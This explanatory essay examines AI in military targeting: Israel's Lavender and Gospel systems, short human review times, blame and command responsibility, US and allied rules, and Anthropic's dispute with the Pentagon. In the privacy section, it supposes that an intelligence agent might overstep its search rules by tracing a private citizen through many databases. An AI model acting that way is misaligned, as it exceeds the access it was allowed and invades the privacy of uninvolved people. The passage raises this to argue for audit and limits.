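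The delay also affects later targets. Cohen's sources said the military had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But the sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even as strikes on Iran continued. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

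### Gospel and Lavender

Unnamed officers are also the main source on how Israel has used its two best-known systems in Gaza. The military has spoken more openly about the purpose of Gospel, which it describes as a way to produce targets quickly, with the aim that the machine's recommendation should match what a human analyst would find. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said that it once generated 100 targets in a day, when the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were correct.

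The account of Lavender comes mostly from six Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine in 2024. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and a sample check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. Officers still spent only about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

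The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It says that Lavender is a database, not a list of people approved for attack. According to the military, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it complies with international law and further restrictions.

The two accounts disagree more about what Lavender does than about how officers reviewed its output. Officers could have been required to examine each target independently and still have spent only 20 seconds doing so. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10 percent figure is right and applies to the whole list, about 3,700 names were wrong, and confirming that each target was a man would have caught only the women among them. The system's logs could show how long officers took, which sources they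 opened and how often they rejected a target, but neither the officers nor the military has published such records.

### Thirty seconds and no sources

Suppose an officer has 30 seconds to review each proposed target. The screen shows an outline on a map, the label "military storage", a score of 0.97, and buttons to approve or refuse. The officer cannot open the photograph or see when anyone last checked the label. Critics describe similar conditions. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

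The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, accepts that AI can support decisions about force but insists that people must make them. It says users need to understand the system's limits, compare its output with other information, have time to do both and be free to reject the output. The officer in this example has a button to reject the output but no basis for deciding whether to press it, so the arrangement fails the ICRC's test.

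More time alone would not fix that. At Minab, the decisive evidence was a recent picture of the building, and a person can recognise a playground in a few seconds.

| | The reviewer sees only the label and the score | The reviewer can open a recent photograph and the source record |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Can catch an obvious slip, such as coordinates in the sea | Might notice a playground |
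| 30 minutes | Can do little more, unless someone else can supply the evidence | Can find out who checked the label and when, and look for conflicting reports |

The ICRC's position is therefore most useful as a design requirement for the whole process. It is also demanding, because few officers could explain how a vehicle detector works and nobody can fully explain a language model's answer. But an officer can sensibly refuse a target without that knowledge if the system shows the age and origin of the evidence.

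#### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in automated systems can act like the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When something goes wrong, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little real control, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it from blame.

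One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that the system had signalled a valve to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. An old database label can lead to the same mistake, because it records what somebody once concluded about a building and the reader takes it as a fact about the building today.

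The officer with 30 seconds is an example of a moral crumple zone. An inquiry would find their name beside the approval and could truthfully report that a human made the final decision. But the officer could not have found the error, so punishing them would not help prevent the next one. The people who chose the time limit and hid the sources had far more control over the outcome.

Elish's idea explains how the wrong person can be blamed, but it does not settle who deserves the blame. An officer who could have opened the photograph and did not bother cannot claim to be blamed unfairly. Minab also shows the risk that nobody takes the blame. The phrase "outdated intelligence" does not identify anyone responsible, and Albergotti's sources spread the fault over thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists.

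People may still dispute the cause of an incident after an inquiry is published. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes the Vincennes shootdown to automation bias, arguing that the crew believed the combat system when it showed the airliner as a fighter. The US Navy's investigation better supports Kahn and colleagues' opposite account, because the system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Without such recordings, the dispute could not be settled. A centaur team's logs therefore protect its members as well as the public.

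#### The commander's responsibility

Many officers would say that AI does not change who is responsible, because commanders have always acted on staff work they could not check and have always answered for the result. This argument works well in the 30-second case, because the commander approved the procedure, or should have known about it, and so answers for a review that could not work. Responsibility does not pass to the software or stop with the most junior person in the chain.

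The comparison with staff advice has other weaknesses. A commander can ask an intelligence officer how they know something, notice if they hesitate, and replace them if they are careless. The officer also has a professional duty to speak up. When software supplies the recommendation, the commander has those safeguards only if someone between the software and the commander has examined the evidence.

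Someone who is answerable in principle may also face few consequences. Just Security explains that a war crime of this kind requires intent, so an honest mistake does not qualify. The United States also treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. That standard could have a perverse effect with AI, because relying on a tool without checking looks more reasonable the better the tool's reputation is.

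Just Security considered a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, because a prosecutor would need to prove only that someone knew, or should have known, of a duty to verify and neglected it. The prosecutor would still have to tie the failure to a particular person, however, and targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander all share the duty. A lawyer who reviews a target using the same outdated label will not find the error either.

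Just Security published its analysis before CNN reported the ignored warnings. If CNN's report is right, it weakens a defence of good faith, although a general warning that entries on Iran were old is not the same as a warning about a school. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission has since found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes more narrowly that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

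Crootof also points out that neither international nor US law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war, so a military can admit a mistake and owe the victims' families nothing. She has long proposed compensating victims without requiring proof of a crime, which would also give the military a reason to prevent such accidents.

#### Could AI protect civilians?

Supporters of AI argue that faster and better-sourced analysis can save civilian lives. The ICRC accepts that it might, because collecting and analysing more information could help people make better decisions. The potential is large. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Software could search a target list for entries that nobody has checked recently and compare each building with new imagery and public maps.

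Such a check seems to have been feasible at Minab. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a fixed target with a recent photograph, checking a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Buildings do not move, so an attacker that chooses to start a war could have much of this work done weeks beforehand. If CNN's sources are right, the problem was already marked in the databases, and commanders chose not to wait for the updates.

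The evidence that AI has protected civilians is poor, and anyone who claims that Maven does so still has to show it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, with no sign that the AI had reduced it. This does not show that AI caused the rise, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

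In the 30-second case, better analysis helps only if it reaches the officer's screen or stops the entry from getting there. A warning such as "last verified in 2013" takes two seconds to read, but it will not help if commanders let staff click past it, or if they use all the time AI saves to add more targets. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and therefore do not get them. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to work on reducing such harm, but Crootof reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth eliminated their posts.

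### What do the rules require?

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve every shot.

The directive covers weapon systems, so it barely applies to intelligence tools such as a program that combines reports and recommends targets. Even a weapon that finds and ranks possible targets counts as only semi-autonomous if an operator selects which ones to attack, and it then usually does not need the special senior review for autonomous weapons. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates a person has chosen raises no difficulty under the directive, regardless of how the person obtained them.

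Other rules fill part of this gap. According to Just Security, US targeting doctrine requires current data and a review of all sources before a target goes on the list. Directive 203 applies to analytic papers whether or not AI helped to write them. The intelligence agencies' 2020 principles for AI call for human judgement, especially where an action could deprive people of their constitutional rights. A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 barred agencies from distributing analysis based solely on AI output unless they told readers, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight.

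Pentagon policy has since put more weight on speed. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and for models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military use. The law of war still applies, but the strategy gives a commander little guidance on how much time a reviewer needs.

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires clear human responsibility for the outcomes of AI systems and a defined means of human control throughout their lives. It covers defence AI in general, so it applies to intelligence tools as well as weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI turn these principles into tasks for each project. NATO's principles, which its members adopted in 2021, similarly call for human responsibility, and for AI that people can understand, trace and switch off if it misbehaves. These principles guide the members but do not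 give a reviewer in a particular headquarters a right to see the sources.

The United States and China also made statements about human control after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

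The commitment would be modest even in writing, because the officer with 30 seconds counts as "involved", as does whoever approved the strike at Minab. A stronger agreement would specify what the person must be able to see and do, but it would require each country to let the other verify how its headquarters work, and neither is likely to accept that.

### Who may limit how the military uses a model?

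The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerns a different responsibility, the supplier's. According to The Intercept (2026), it followed a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon refused to accept any limits beyond the law, including Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), President Trump's order to drop the company also covered military contractors. The military reportedly still used Claude in the first strikes on Iran.

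The Pentagon has a serious argument that voters can remove a government but not a software company, and that a commander should not need a supplier's permission during a crisis. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An intelligence cell would have good reason to worry if a supplier could change or withdraw a model during a war.

Anthropic can reply that a company may decide what it sells, and that it knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. Crootof emphasises the second point. Military contractors seldom play down what their products can do, so she treats Anthropic's warning that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons as good evidence that it was. But that reasoning supports a limit on autonomous weapons much better than one on surveillance, where Anthropic's main objection was that the system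 might work too well.

The courts have not settled the matter. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of the government's supply-chain-risk designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that says no, not which uses of AI in intelligence are acceptable.

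Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike on the school. A person reportedly approved it, so the weapon was not fully autonomous, and the target was not in the United States. A limit aimed at this kind of error would forbid using a model's output in a target nomination until a person had checked its sources. A supplier could write that into a contract but could rarely see whether the customer complied. Crootof concludes that companies are a structurally weak check on the military and that the public should not depend on them. Congress can set conditions on funding and demand records, but this check can be weak too, as when its members failed to obtain the Minab report.

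### Privacy and surveillance

Anthropic's other concern, surveillance, is directly relevant to intelligence work. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and online activity from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and analysts never had time to combine them all. Amodei argued during the dispute that AI can assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, at very large scale. A rule that relied on analysts having too little time to do this therefore protects people less than it used to, even if its wording is the same.

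US agencies have rules on how analysts may search for and keep information about Americans. In a centaur team, an agent that chooses its own searches might break them. An analyst looking into the brigade's fuel supplier would normally stop if the search led to a private citizen in Ohio, but an agent might look for that person in twenty more databases and put the results in a summary. The task-setter should therefore limit which people the agent may search for, as well as which databases it may use. An auditor should be able to see every search, including those whose results were left out of the report.

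Foreigners have far less protection under US law, and in a war they may have almost none in practice. According to +972's sources, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. When a system scores a whole population, an error in one person's data can do more harm than a loss of privacy. A man who borrows a militant's phone or shares a militant's name may be put on a list that he cannot see or challenge.
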